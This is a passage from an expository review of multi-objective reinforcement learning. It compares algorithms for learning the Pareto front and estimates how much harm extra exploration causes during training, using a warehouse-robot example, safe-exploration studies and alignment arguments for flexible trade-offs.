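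An indirect leg always succeeds, and a direct leg succeeds 90% of the time. The best policy is to fly out directly and return indirectly, which completes 90% of missions. Flying out indirectly and returning directly also completes 90% but takes longer.

The standard multi-objective Q-learner found the best policy in one of 20 training attempts, each of 20,000 runs. When the ship reaches B, it has received no reward for mission success, whichever way it flew out. A direct flight home is faster than an indirect one, and its 90% success rate meets the 88% requirement, so the learner always plans to return directly. A direct flight out would then lower the overall success rate to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the learner chooses an indirect flight out. The right choice at B depends on the 10% of direct outbound flights that fail, but the values stored at B contain no information about them.

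Noise causes a separate problem. Teleporting out and returning indirectly completes 85% of missions, short of the required 88%, so an overestimate of 0.03 is enough to make this policy look acceptable. With a constant learning rate, the learner kept switching between policies and sometimes settled on one that missed the requirement. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, all 20 attempts settled on the same wrong policy. Less noise made the learner consistent but did not fix how it chose a policy, and its one earlier success was probably luck.

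Two changes fixed the problem on this task. With a reward of −1 for every failed mission, the learner found the best policy in all 20 attempts, but it learned the wrong policy again when one intermediate state was added between the direct flight and its possible failure. A modified algorithm that also keeps statistics on runs that never reach the current state succeeded in all 20 attempts on the original task. Vincent's K-learning (2024) instead bases each choice on the whole history of the run, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

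The experiments cover only single-policy learning with one threshold rule. Ding and colleagues expect the same problems in full-front learning, and worse ones with neural networks, which add further errors. Linear weights are much less sensitive to error, because a small error in a weighted sum can cause only a small loss, while a small error with a threshold can make an unacceptable policy look best.

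### Picking the next preference

An operator who is content with linear weights does not have to try them at regular intervals. *Optimistic linear support* uses the policies found so far to choose the next weight. For the robot, it works as follows:

1. It trains for speed alone and finds the dock, (9, 7). It trains for energy saving alone and finds the corridor, (2, 9).
2. It calculates the speed weight at which these two tie, 2/9, where both score about 7.44.
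3. It calculates how much better an undiscovered policy could be at that weight. Step 1 showed that no policy exceeds 9 on either objective, so no policy can score more than 9, and the possible improvement is 1.56.
4. It trains at the weight with the largest possible improvement, here 2/9. The best score is still 7.44, so the search ends.

This takes three rounds of training instead of the eleven that evenly spaced weights took. If step 4 had found a new policy, it would have tied with the corridor at one weight and with the dock at another, and the search would have continued at whichever of those weights left more room for improvement.

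The procedure sends the agent to the weights where its best policies are hardest to tell apart. A robot that samples at a weight of 2/9 until it knows which route is better will never stop, so the designer has to set an accuracy at which the search can end. An accuracy of 0.1 again requires about 6,400 visits to the dock.

Optimistic linear support cannot find points in a dent of the front. Li and colleagues point out that it also finds only the corners of the front, not the faces between them. The method depends on each round of training finding the best policy for its weight. If training for speed had stopped at a policy worth 8, the estimate of what remained to be found would have been too low.

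### Moving between neighbouring corners

Li and colleagues avoid most of this repeated optimisation. They prove that two deterministic policies at neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ in only one state.

With two objectives, as the weight on speed rises from 0 to 1, the best policy changes its action in a state at the weight where two actions there tie. Two states change at exactly the same weight only by numerical coincidence. The chance of this is zero if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous range, but it could still happen if a designer writes round numbers into a reward table.

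The search first finds one corner of the front by solving a single weighted problem. It then calculates the returns of all policies that differ from that corner's policy in a single state, discards the dominated ones, and constructs the smallest convex shape that contains the rest and the starting corner. Every face of the true front that meets the starting corner is also a face of this shape. A small linear program identifies which of the shape's faces at that corner are on the front, and the search moves on to their other corners. Li and colleagues prove that these moves reach every corner.

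With $S$ states and $A$ actions, each policy has $S(A-1)$ such neighbours. With 8 states and 7 actions, that is 48 neighbours out of 5,764,801 deterministic policies. In tests with 5 or 8 states, 5 to 7 actions and three objectives, the search found every face of the front. In problems with four objectives, it also found the corners faster than optimistic linear support, except in the smallest problems, where both were quick.

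The method assumes a known model. It calculates each neighbour's return from the transition probabilities and rewards, so the agent doesn't have to try anything. Li and colleagues leave unknown models to future work and warn that errors in evaluating policies could shift the estimated front away from the true one. Without a model, the saving could disappear. The larger warehouse from the previous section, with 100 states and 4 actions, has 300 neighbours per corner. If each needed 6,400 runs of its own, checking one corner would take 1.92 million runs.

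### Training a population of policies

Robots with continuous controls have too many possible policies for a search to list neighbours or keep tables. Xu and colleagues (2020) developed prediction-guided evolutionary search, or PGMORL, for such tasks. PGMORL starts by training several neural-network policies under different weights on the objectives. It uses their progress to fit a model that predicts how further training under each weight would change each policy's returns. It then trains the combinations of policy and weight that are predicted to improve the front most, keeps the non-dominated results, and repeats.

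Each policy explores by making small random changes to its current behaviour, so the search spreads outward from existing policies and can miss parts of the front that require very different behaviour. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, report that PGMORL's prediction model can be inaccurate and that the search can stay stuck at a local optimum for a long time. They are promoting a rival method, but it uses the same evolutionary framework as PGMORL, so the comparison is fairly direct.

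Their method replaces the predictions by calculating, for each policy, the direction of change that improves all objectives at the same rate. Suppose a policy has two adjustable numbers, and the gradients, which point in the direction of fastest improvement, are (2, 0) for speed and (0, 1) for energy saving. Weighting them by 0.2 and 0.8 gives the direction (0.4, 0.8). A small step in that direction improves both objectives at a rate of 0.8. When no direction improves every objective, the policy may have reached the front.

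To keep the policies spread out, Hu and Luo divide the objective space into sectors and choose at random among the best policies in each. Later in training, they also push policies on either side of a large gap towards each other. Their method's average hypervolume over six runs was higher than PGMORL's in all seven simulated robot tasks, by 18% for a walking robot but by only 0.1% for HalfCheetah, a running robot. Without the gap-filling step, their method did worse than PGMORL on a humanoid robot, so a good part of its advantage comes from that step.

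### Extending policies along the front

*Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes C-MORL, a method whose main idea is to fill gaps in the Pareto front. C-MORL starts with a few policies, each trained for a fixed preference, and then repeats two steps.

First it selects the non-dominated policies with the most empty space around them. It measures this space by dividing the distance between a policy's two neighbours on each objective by that objective's full range, and summing across objectives. Then it extends each selected policy in several directions by maximising each objective in turn, while requiring every other return to stay above a fraction β of its current value.

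With β = 0.9, a policy that returns 8 on energy saving can drop as low as 7.2 while the search improves its speed. The next step starts from 7.2 and allows a drop to 6.48, so the search can move far along the front over several steps. These limits only guide the search and do not keep the agent safe while it learns. The rule also needs positive returns, because a return of −10 would set the minimum at −9, which the current policy already fails to meet.

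Liu and colleagues compared C-MORL with six other methods on ten tasks. For each task, the table gives the hypervolumes of C-MORL and its closest rival, with the spread across runs. The units differ from row to row.

| Task | Steps of interaction | C-MORL | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecart | 0.5 million | 6.77 ± 0.88 | GPI-LS, 6.05 ± 0.37 |
| Lunar lander, 4 objectives | 0.5 million | 1.12 ± 0.03 | GPI-LS, 1.06 ± 0.16 |
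| Fruit tree, 6 objectives | 0.5 million | 3.67 ± 0.14 | Envelope, 3.66 ± 0.23 |
| Hopper, 2 objectives | 1.5 million | 1.39 ± 0.01 | Q-Pensieve, 1.26 ± 0.01 |
| Hopper, 3 objectives | 2 million | 2.29 ± 0.01 | MORL/D, 1.94 ± 0.05 |
| Ant, 2 objectives | 1.5 million | 3.13 ± 0.20 | GPI-LS, 3.10 ± 0.25 |
| Ant, 3 objectives | 2 million | 4.09 ± 0.13 | Q-Pensieve, 3.82 ± 0.43 |
| Humanoid, 2 objectives | 1.5 million | 3.43 ± 0.06 | CAPQL, 3.30 ± 0.05 |
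| Building heating, 3 objectives | 2 million | 1.15 ± 0.00 | Q-Pensieve, 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| Building heating, 9 objectives | 2.5 million | 7.93 ± 0.07 | Q-Pensieve, 7.28 ± 0.57 |

C-MORL has the highest average in all ten tasks, but in five of them its range overlaps with that of the next-best method. Liu and colleagues claim gains of up to 35%, which matches C-MORL's lead over GPI-LS on the three-objective hopper, but its lead over the next-best method there is 18%. On expected utility, the average score that users with different preferences would get from the best available policy, C-MORL scored highest in nine tasks and GPI-LS scored highest on Minecart.

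C-MORL's advantage is clearest in tasks with many objectives. The number of optimisation problems it solves grows linearly with the number of objectives, while the number of steps PGMORL takes to choose policies grows exponentially. On the nine-objective building task, PGMORL and two other methods had not finished after 100 hours.

Any of these budgets may have been too small to find the whole front. On the two-objective hopper, doubling C-MORL's budget to 3 million steps raised its hypervolume by 4%. On the original budget, starting with 11 policies instead of 6 lowered the hypervolume because each policy got less training.

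### Ruling out regions one at a time

The population methods give no indication of what they have missed. Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), the method of Röpke and colleagues, keeps track of where undiscovered policies could still be:

1. It maximises each objective on its own, which gives the first policies and an upper limit for each objective. It also finds a lower limit for each.
2. It chooses a point called the *referent* on the edge of the region that its policies already dominate.
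3. It runs a *Pareto oracle*, a training procedure that searches for a policy better than the referent on every objective.
4. If the oracle finds a policy, IPRO rules out everything the policy dominates and everything that would beat it on every objective. If the oracle finds none, IPRO rules out everything that would beat the referent on every objective.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the remaining gaps are smaller than a chosen tolerance.

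If the robot can choose between the corridor and the dock at random, its front is the line from (2, 9) to (9, 7). Step 1 finds the two ends and shows that neither objective can exceed 9. Any other policy on the front must then lie in the rectangle between (2, 7) and (9, 9), whose lower-left corner, (2, 7), is the referent.

The oracle maximises the smaller of the two improvements over the referent, each divided by the range of that objective on the front:

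$$\min\left\{\frac{V_1-2}{7},\ \frac{V_2-7}{2}\right\}$$

A robot that takes the dock with probability $p$ has a vector return of $(2+7p,\ 9-2p)$, so the two terms are $p$ and $1-p$. The smaller term is largest at $p = 1/2$, so the oracle finds the even mixture, (5.5, 8). No linear weight makes this mixture the unique optimum. Two smaller rectangles remain, one from (2, 8) to (5.5, 9) and the other from (5.5, 7) to (9, 8).

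IPRO can now bound what it is missing. For the upper corner $\mathbf{u}$ of each remaining rectangle, it finds the known policy that falls short of that corner by the least, and takes the worst case:

$$\max_{\mathbf{u}}\ \min_{\mathbf{V}}\ \max_i\,(u_i - V_i)$$

Before the step, the only upper corner was (9, 9), and the dock fell short of it by 2. After the step, the even mixture fell short of (5.5, 9) by 1 and the dock fell short of (9, 8) by 1. The bound is therefore 1, which means that for any undiscovered trade-off, the robot already has a policy that is at most 1 worse on each objective.

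The bound holds for shortfalls, but Röpke and colleagues state it for absolute differences, and the robot is a counterexample to that version. Before the step, the even mixture differed by 3.5 in speed from both known policies, although their formula gives a bound of 2.

If the robot has to use a deterministic policy, the same query fails, because the only other route, the main aisle, has an energy saving of 6. This one failed search shows that the corridor and the dock are the whole front, but it takes a full round of training to look for a policy that does not exist. If the front's range on each objective is ten times the tolerance, IPRO may need up to 19 queries for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four.

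All of this assumes that the oracle is right. If a neural network fails to find a policy that exists, IPRO rules out a region that contains part of the front. IPRO corrects the mistake if a later policy contradicts it, but otherwise that part of the front stays missing and the bound is wrong.

Step 1 can also be hazardous. Both IPRO and optimistic linear support train for each objective alone, and training for speed alone sends the robot to the dock. To find its lower limits, IPRO also trains the agent to perform as badly as possible on each objective. A designer who knows rough limits can supply them and skip this training.

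Röpke and colleagues did supply the limits in their experiments. They tested IPRO with three standard learning algorithms as oracles (PPO, A2C and DQN), with five runs each. They compared it with GPI-LS and Envelope, which rely on linear weights, and with Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN), which was designed for environments without randomness. The table shows how far each method fell short on the trade-off along the front that its policies covered worst, so lower is better.

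| Method | Deep Sea Treasure, 2 objectives | Minecart, 3 objectives | Reacher, 4 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the fuel needed to reach it. The front is not convex, so the two linear methods miss part of it. They do best on Minecart, a mining task designed to have a convex front. IPRO does well on all three tasks with the A2C oracle. The exact front was not known for every task, so Röpke and colleagues pooled the policies from all the methods and measured utility losses against them. These losses don't account for trade-offs that every method missed.

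Like the Q-learners that failed at Space Traders, IPRO with DQN bases its choices on the rewards collected in the current run, although its goal is defined by averages over all runs. That may explain its weak result on Minecart, which involves randomness, but it also did badly on Reacher, which is deterministic.

IPRO needed many environment steps to get these results. With PPO, each query used 30,000 steps on Deep Sea Treasure, 25,000 on Minecart and 7,500 on Reacher, and on Minecart IPRO was still improving at around 10 million steps. The learning curves also leave out a pretraining phase. For PPO on Minecart, the settings list 100 pretraining iterations and 20,000 pretraining steps, which adds 2 million steps if the 20,000 is per iteration. Röpke and colleagues acknowledge that IPRO needs more samples than the competing methods on Deep Sea Treasure and Reacher because it learns one policy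 at a time.

### Matching the procedure to the problem

A designer should first check whether she has an accurate model of the environment, because with one she can search for the front by calculation alone, without further interaction. After that, the choice depends mainly on the size of the problem and on whether linear weights can express what the operator might want.

| Problem | Procedure | Interaction it demands |
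|---|---|---|
| Few states, accurate model | Vertex search | None beyond what it took to build the model |
| Few states, no randomness, dents in the front | Pareto Q-learning | Repeated tries of every action in every state, shared by the whole front |
| Linear preferences, few corners | Optimistic linear support | With two objectives, one round of training per corner and one per tie between neighbours |
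| Continuous controls or many objectives | C-MORL | 1.5 to 2.5 million steps in the robot and building tests |
| Deterministic policies in a random environment, or a need to bound what is missing | IPRO with a PPO or A2C oracle | One round of training per policy found or region ruled out, and about 10 million steps on Minecart |

PGMORL is harder to recommend for a new project because C-MORL achieved a higher hypervolume with the same number of steps on the six robot and building tasks that both completed. Plain multi-objective Q-learning is a poor choice when the environment is random and the operator's preferences include a threshold, such as damage in at most 10% of runs, even for a problem as small as Space Traders.

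## Finding where the extra exploration becomes dangerous

Sample complexity and step counts weight every run equally, but the warehouse robot does damage on runs through the loading dock and not on runs through the wall corridor. The harm from extra exploration therefore depends on where the extra runs go.

The agent can also do damage both while it learns and later, when somebody uses one of the policies it returns. An operator who has the whole front can decide never to use the dock policy, but the robot must already have driven through the dock many times to learn how that policy performs, and any damage it did there remains.

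### Measuring a hazard precisely

If the standard deviation of scores from run to run were about 0.87 instead of 2, the operator whose speed weight is 0.1 would have a robot that could rule out the dock after 10 tries, by the same rule as before. An operator who wants a policy within 0.1 of the best at every weight would need 121 times as many tries, or 1,210. The expected number of incidents at the dock would rise from 10 × 0.3 = 3 to 1,210 × 0.3 = 363.

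| Standard deviation of scores | Dock incidents if the speed weight is known to be 0.1 | Dock incidents for every weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 3 | 363 |
| 2 | 16 | 1,920 |

A few visits show that the dock is a poor choice for this operator, but learning exactly how good it is takes many more. Those additional visits cause the extra damage.

The same holds for the damage rate. After $n$ runs through the dock, the estimated rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/n}$. About 21 runs, with about 6 incidents, are enough to put a rate of 0.30 two standard errors above a limit of 0.10. Estimating the rate to within 0.02 (two standard errors) takes 2,100 runs, with about 630 incidents.

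*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) describes this problem in an earlier method by Geibel and Wysotzki, which learns the probability that each state leads to an accident. The agent has to reach accident states repeatedly before its estimates become useful. In the paper's tests, this took about 3,000 episodes with a simulated helicopter and about 6,000 with a pole balanced on a cart. In a business simulator, too few companies went bankrupt for the agent to learn the risk at all.

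An agent can sometimes learn to recognise hazards without visiting them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a user labelled imagined behaviour, and the model trained on those labels classified every unsafe state correctly, although the agent had visited none of them in training. The comparison methods could get labels only for states their agents had reached. Those agents tended not to reach unsafe states, so they never learned about them and often crashed after training.

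The robot could learn from such labels that collisions are bad, but not whether the dock causes damage in 20% or 30% of runs. An operator needs to know that rate to weigh the dock against the corridor.

### Bonuses for the unfamiliar

Exploration bonuses can send an agent into states that a sensible policy would avoid. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the classic version, the upper confidence bound, which adds a bonus to each action's estimated return. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the action more often. While exploring, PF-UCB follows only its own bonus, without the estimated return.

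Suppose the robot starts with records from a careful human driver, who took the corridor 1,000 times and each of the other routes once. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs on a route, so the dock's bonus is about 32 times the corridor's. A robot that follows only the bonus will use the dock and the main aisle until each has 1,000 runs. That causes about 300 incidents at the dock and 50 in the aisle.

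If speed and energy saving are the only objectives, no preference selects the aisle, so the incidents there serve no purpose. In the earlier comparison, a learner that observes its rewards needs 24 tries, which would cause about one incident in the aisle, while a learner that sets its rewards to zero needs 6,400, which would cause about 320.

García and Fernández base their definition of risk on the same link between danger and unfamiliarity. They call a state *unknown* if it is far from every state the agent has stored, and they assume that all accident states are unknown at first because the agent's first stored states come from a safe controller. Many unknown states are harmless, but a bonus that depends only on visit counts is just as large for a dangerous state as for a harmless one.

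Population methods such as C-MORL don't need a visit-count bonus, but they can still reach dangerous states, because some trade-offs on the front require visiting them.

### Damage as an objective

A natural response is to make avoiding damage one of the robot's objectives. Hayes and colleagues give a good reason to do this: it makes the robot's choices easier to explain. If a household robot breaks a vase, separate estimates for each objective can show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%, while a single blended score can show only that swerving was worth less.

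With damage counted as a negative reward, the three routes have these vector returns:

| Route | Speed | Energy saving | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, wall corridor | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| B, main aisle | 5 | 6 | −0.05 |
| C, loading dock | 9 | 7 | −0.30 |

The dock no longer dominates the aisle, because the aisle causes less damage. The corridor saves more energy and causes less damage than the aisle, but it is slower. All three routes are now non-dominated, so the front has grown from two points to three and still contains the dock.

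A new objective can remove a policy from the front only if another policy ties with it on all the old objectives. Another route could dominate the dock only if it were at least as good on speed, energy saving and damage, and no other route is.

When it learns the full front, the robot also has no reason to discard the main aisle early, so it must measure the aisle accurately too. An operator with weights of 0.03 on speed, 0.01 on energy saving and 0.96 on damage gives the aisle a score of 0.162, the corridor 0.150 and the dock 0.052. Her damage weight has to be large because the damage rates are small numbers.

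The danger is greatest at the ends of the front. One end holds the best policy for an operator who gives damage almost no weight, and full-front learning has to find that policy even if no such operator exists. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar objection to treating safety as an objective, because whether the learned policy is safe then depends on the preference. If speed and energy saving have equal weight, the dock beats the corridor unless damage has almost 17 times the weight of either. A limit on damage would exclude the dock whatever the weights.

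Wind farms have the same conflict. Turning some turbines slightly out of the wind can raise the farm's total power, but it puts more strain on their components. Hayes and colleagues would like operators to see the full range of strategies, from those that spare the components to those that maximise power. A controller would have to run real turbines under heavy strain to learn the strategies that maximise power on them.

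*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) includes a test task in which the reward conflicts with safety. A double pendulum earns more reward the higher it lifts its tip, up to a height of 4, but every step above 3 counts as a safety violation. If height and safety violations were separate objectives, the policy at the height end of the front would spend as much time as it could in the unsafe zone.

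Optimistic linear support and IPRO search these ends first. If damage is an objective, IPRO also finds the lower limits by training the agent to cause as much damage as it can. For the robot with three routes, this policy just takes the dock route, but in a larger warehouse it could ram the shelves.

García and Fernández's experiments show what happens at both ends. Geibel and Wysotzki's method gives each state the score

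$$\xi V(s) - \rho(s)$$

where $V$ is the expected return, $\rho$ is the probability of an accident and $\xi$ sets how much the return counts. This is a linear scalarisation with safety as one of two objectives. In a car-parking task, the agent earned more at $\xi = 1$ than at lower settings but kept crashing into the wall. In the pole task, an agent with $\xi = 0$ had fewer failures once it had learned the risks, but it balanced the pole poorly. Learning the whole range means training at the reckless settings too.

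### Harm that ends the learning

García and Fernández define an *error state* as one in which the run ends with damage or injury to the agent or anything else. After a crash in a simulator, the next run begins with an intact helicopter. PF-UCB's guarantee also assumes that the agent can always start another run, which may be false for a physical robot.

Suppose one in ten incidents at the dock destroys the robot, a chance of 0.03 per run. If the robot needs to try the dock only 10 times, it survives with probability $0.97^{10}$, or 74%, but if it needs 1,210 tries, that probability falls to $0.97^{1210}$, or about one in $10^{16}$. The warehouse would have to replace it about 36 times to finish measuring the front.

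If the incidents injure people, their expected number is a poor guide to what is acceptable. The warehouse can budget for 36 robots, but even one serious injury may be enough to stop the project.

### When the full front adds little harm

An operator with a speed weight of 0.4 sends her robot to the dock anyway. With a standard deviation of 0.87, the robot can settle on it after 5 tries of each route. Now compare the first 2,420 runs, leaving out the few through the main aisle:

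| Speed weight | Incidents, single-policy learning | Incidents, full-front learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 363 |
| 0.4 | about 725 | 363 |

In the second case, full-front learning halves the damage, because half of its runs go through the corridor. This reduction lasts only until learning ends, when this operator will choose the dock policy and have 0.3 incidents per run either way. Full-front learning adds the most harm when the operator would have chosen a safe policy and the rest of the front is dangerous.

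The comparison also assumes that the agent trains in the real warehouse. In a simulator, the only loss from a visit to the dock is computing time. Paolo and colleagues see this as the reason most successes of reinforcement learning are in simulated environments. Their example of training on a real system is an agent that learns to control a data centre's cooling by trial and error and could overheat the equipment while it learns.

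They also warn that simulators are not always accurate enough, and that some systems have no simulator. If the simulator is inaccurate, a designer may have to test policies from the simulated front on the real machine, and each test brings back some of the risk. She can limit this risk by testing only the policies she might use, but the others remain unverified.

### Failures counted during training

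García and Fernández counted failures during learning in four simulated tasks: parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and running a company. Their algorithm, PI-SRL, requires an existing controller that is safe but mediocre. It first imitates the controller, storing the action for each state it meets, and then tries to improve on it. In a state close to a stored one, the agent takes the stored action plus random noise, and in any other state it follows the original controller. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, sets how much risk the agent takes.

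For the car, they averaged the results of ten executions of 500 attempts each:

| Noise σ | Collisions in 500 attempts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No better than the imitated policy |
| 0.0009 | 0 | Slightly better |
| 0.09 | 78.8 | The highest, about 6.1 per attempt |
| 0.9 | Many more | Lower again |

The original controller averaged 4.75 per attempt. The best setting averaged about 29% more but crashed in roughly one attempt in six. The original controller took a long path around an obstacle, while in a high-risk run PI-SRL first found a shorter path that passed closer to the obstacle, and later a still shorter one on the other side. An agent that kept well clear of the danger could not have found these better paths, because they ran closer to it.

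The helicopter results are more encouraging. The imitated policy averaged about −85,000 per episode. With σ = 0.0009, the agent improved this to about −36,000 without crashing. With σ = 0.009, it reached about −15,000 but had some crashes. More than two thirds of the improvement came at a noise level that caused no crashes. García and Fernández attribute the difference between tasks to the distance between the states the agent already knows and the states where accidents happen. For the helicopter, this distance is large from the start.

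In all four tasks, more noise led to more failures, and beyond some point adding noise no longer improved the policy. That supports the link between exploration and harm, but each PI-SRL agent was learning from a single reward. The experiments don't measure how much exploration an agent would need to learn the full front in these tasks, or how dangerous that exploration would be.

The timing of failures varies. In the pole-balancing task at high risk, 126 failures came in the first 4,000 trials and 117 in the next 8,000, so the failure rate fell by more than half. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports far fewer violations late in training. If this pattern is typical, a full-front learner that starts each new policy from scratch would repeat the accident-prone early phase every time, while one that extends existing policies might avoid some of it.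 But in the helicopter task, PI-SRL's crashes came late, while those of a rival evolutionary method came early.

Some recent safe-learning studies also examine the harm that agents do during training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safe-learning methods on eight simulated robot tasks, with 500 million training steps per experiment, and measured violations during training separately from the safety of the final policy. No method did best across all the tasks.

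The harm during training can depend heavily on the method, not just on the amount of exploration. In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a method that learns the penalty for violations along with the policy significantly exceeded its safety limits during training. Two other methods recovered quickly from an unsafe start, and one of them, RL-SGF, kept violations below 0.4% even in its least favourable setting.

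The size of the policy can matter too. *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020) counted a robot arm's collisions during training. The policies with the most adjustable parameters learned the task but also caused the most collisions. Training was safer when the reward penalised violations of the safety limits.

Testing finished policies can be a sound way to check what an operator will get, but it leaves out any accidents that happened while the agent was learning. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, bases its safety comparison on 10,000 episodes per method, run with policies selected from training.

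No published study appears to have compared training-time harm between full-front and single-policy learners. The rise from 3 incidents to 363 is a calculation for one small example, and nobody has shown how large the difference is in a realistic environment. Researchers could measure it in existing simulators by recording safety costs at every training step for a full-front learner and for single-policy learners at several preferences.

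Measuring the danger of exploration would also require a control group that doesn't explore. García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance in the car's steering and turned off exploration by setting σ to zero. The policy, which had previously parked without accidents, then kept hitting the wall. Someone who only counted failures would have wrongly attributed those collisions to exploration.

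## Deciding how much of the front to learn

A designer can reduce exploration before choosing an algorithm by deciding which trade-offs the agent has to learn. If nobody will ever want the loading dock, the warehouse robot needs only enough runs there to confirm this. But she makes this decision before training, when she knows least about the trade-offs and perhaps about the people who will use the robot.

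### Reasons to learn all of it

Much of the case for full-front learning comes from research on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act as people want. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, observe that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require weighing several conflicting factors. They propose agents with a separate utility for each factor and a non-linear rule for choosing actions.

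*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replies to the proposal by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton that maximising a single reward is enough to produce intelligence. It argues that the desired trade-off can change over time, because people are unlikely to specify rewards correctly at the first attempt, disagree about values and change their priorities. An agent that has learned about every reward separately can switch to a new trade-off almost immediately, while an agent that has seen only a blended reward has nothing to base the switch on.

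They want future systems to follow a *review-and-adjust* cycle. The agent learns the best policies for all possible preferences, someone selects one, and an overseer reviews what it does. If the trade-off was wrong, the overseer selects another policy without retraining the agent. If the agent misjudged the returns, it trains further. If the designer left out an objective, she has to change the system itself. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a traffic controller that treats pollution as one number until somebody sees on a map that the level around a school is too high.

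Hayes and colleagues object that an engineer who fixes the weights in advance is making a decision that belongs to someone else, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. They also cite a case in which looking at more policies helped. One study trained a controller for a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly, on a single reward that blended the two goals, and got acceptable results. A later study tried several other ways of combining the goals and found better policies.

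When several groups have a stake in the result, the agent can learn the front and let the groups choose a policy by consultation or vote. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) suggests this but warns that it takes time and has the known flaws of voting systems. The paper also describes an agent, built by Harland and colleagues in 2023, that learns a set of policies and watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of what the person wants and changes policy.

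Most of these arguments support keeping the rewards separate, which a single-policy learner can do too. A robot that learns only one route can still report how much speed and energy saving that route gives. Only switching immediately to *any* preference requires the whole front. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a post for AI safety researchers, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley write of learning all the optimal policies "or a subset thereof". A commenter asked what multi-objective learning offers beyond the obvious consequences of splitting a reward into channels. Their reply listed easier specification, better trade-offs and flexibility when values change. Only the flexibility depends on how much of the front the agent has learned.

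### Reasons to learn less

The front can contain far more points than an operator needs. *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example with $N$ decisions in a row and two options at each. The possible returns are $(x,\ 2^N - 1 - x)$ for every whole number $x$ from 0 to $2^N - 1$, and all of them are on the front. Ten decisions give 1,024 points, and twenty give more than a million. An operator who ranks returns by a weighted sum of the two objectives needs only the two endpoints, because the points lie on a straight line and one end always scores at least as high as every other point.

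Hayes and colleagues therefore recommend starting from what the designer knows about the user. An agent that learns the whole front by default may spend most of its effort on policies the user would never choose. It may also have to visit dangerous states to learn the policies at the ends of the front, as the robot does at the dock.

Learning the full front also only postpones finding out what the user wants. Michailidis and colleagues got more than 60 policies from a standard method on a transport-planning task with ten objectives, and somebody would still have to choose among them. For large sets, Hayes and colleagues point to a method that fits a model of the user's preferences to her comparisons of policies. If the designer has to ask about preferences anyway, asking earlier could reduce the amount of exploration needed.

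People judge trade-offs better when they can see them, but rough estimates are enough to show a trade-off, so a designer can ask the operator earlier. Suppose speed and energy saving each vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. After 53 tries of each route, two standard errors are about 0.55, which is precise enough to show the operator that the dock is about 7 points faster than the corridor and saves about 2 points less energy. Those tries cause about 16 incidents at the dock, compared with 1,920 for learning the whole front. The designer can show the operator this rough front, ask what she can rule out, and then decide where the robot needs better estimates.

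### A restricted range of weights

Suppose the operator is sure that speed's weight is below 0.15. The corridor scores $9 - 7w$ and the dock $7 + 2w$, so the corridor leads by $2 - 9w$. This lead is smallest at the top of the range, where it is $2 - 9 \times 0.15 = 0.65$. The dock is never best, and the robot has to detect a gap of 0.65 instead of 0.1. By the earlier rule, the number of tries falls by a factor of

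$$\left(\frac{0.65}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 42$$

which takes it from 6,400 of each route to 152. The main aisle trails by at least 2.1 in this range and needs 15.

| What the operator knows about speed's weight | Smallest gap the robot must detect | Tries of the corridor and of the dock | Dock incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.1 | 1.1 | 53 each | 16 |
| 0 to 0.15 | 0.65 | 152 each | 46 |
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.2 | 1,600 each | 480 |
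| 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.1 | 6,400 each | 1,920 |
| 0.30 to 1 | 0.7 | 131 each | 39 |
| Nothing | 0.1 | 6,400 each | 1,920 |

The width of the operator's range of weights matters much less than whether it contains the tie at 2/9. Narrowing the weight to between 0.20 and 0.25 does not reduce the robot's exploration, because either route could still be best. Knowing only that the weight is above 0.30 avoids almost all the exploration, though it does not prevent the damage, because the robot will use the dock afterwards. A designer should therefore ask which side of a tie the operator is on before asking for an exact weight.

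Some ranges of weights come from outside the project. Hayes and colleagues note that when the objectives are goods traded on a market, their prices are the weights. A warehouse could get a range from the cost of a late parcel and the highest and lowest prices it has paid for electricity.

The saving also depends on the algorithm. PF-UCB ignores the rewards while it explores, so it would send the robot to the dock as often as before. To benefit from a restricted range, the agent has to use the rewards it observes to rule out options that cannot be optimal within that range.

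### Minimum levels

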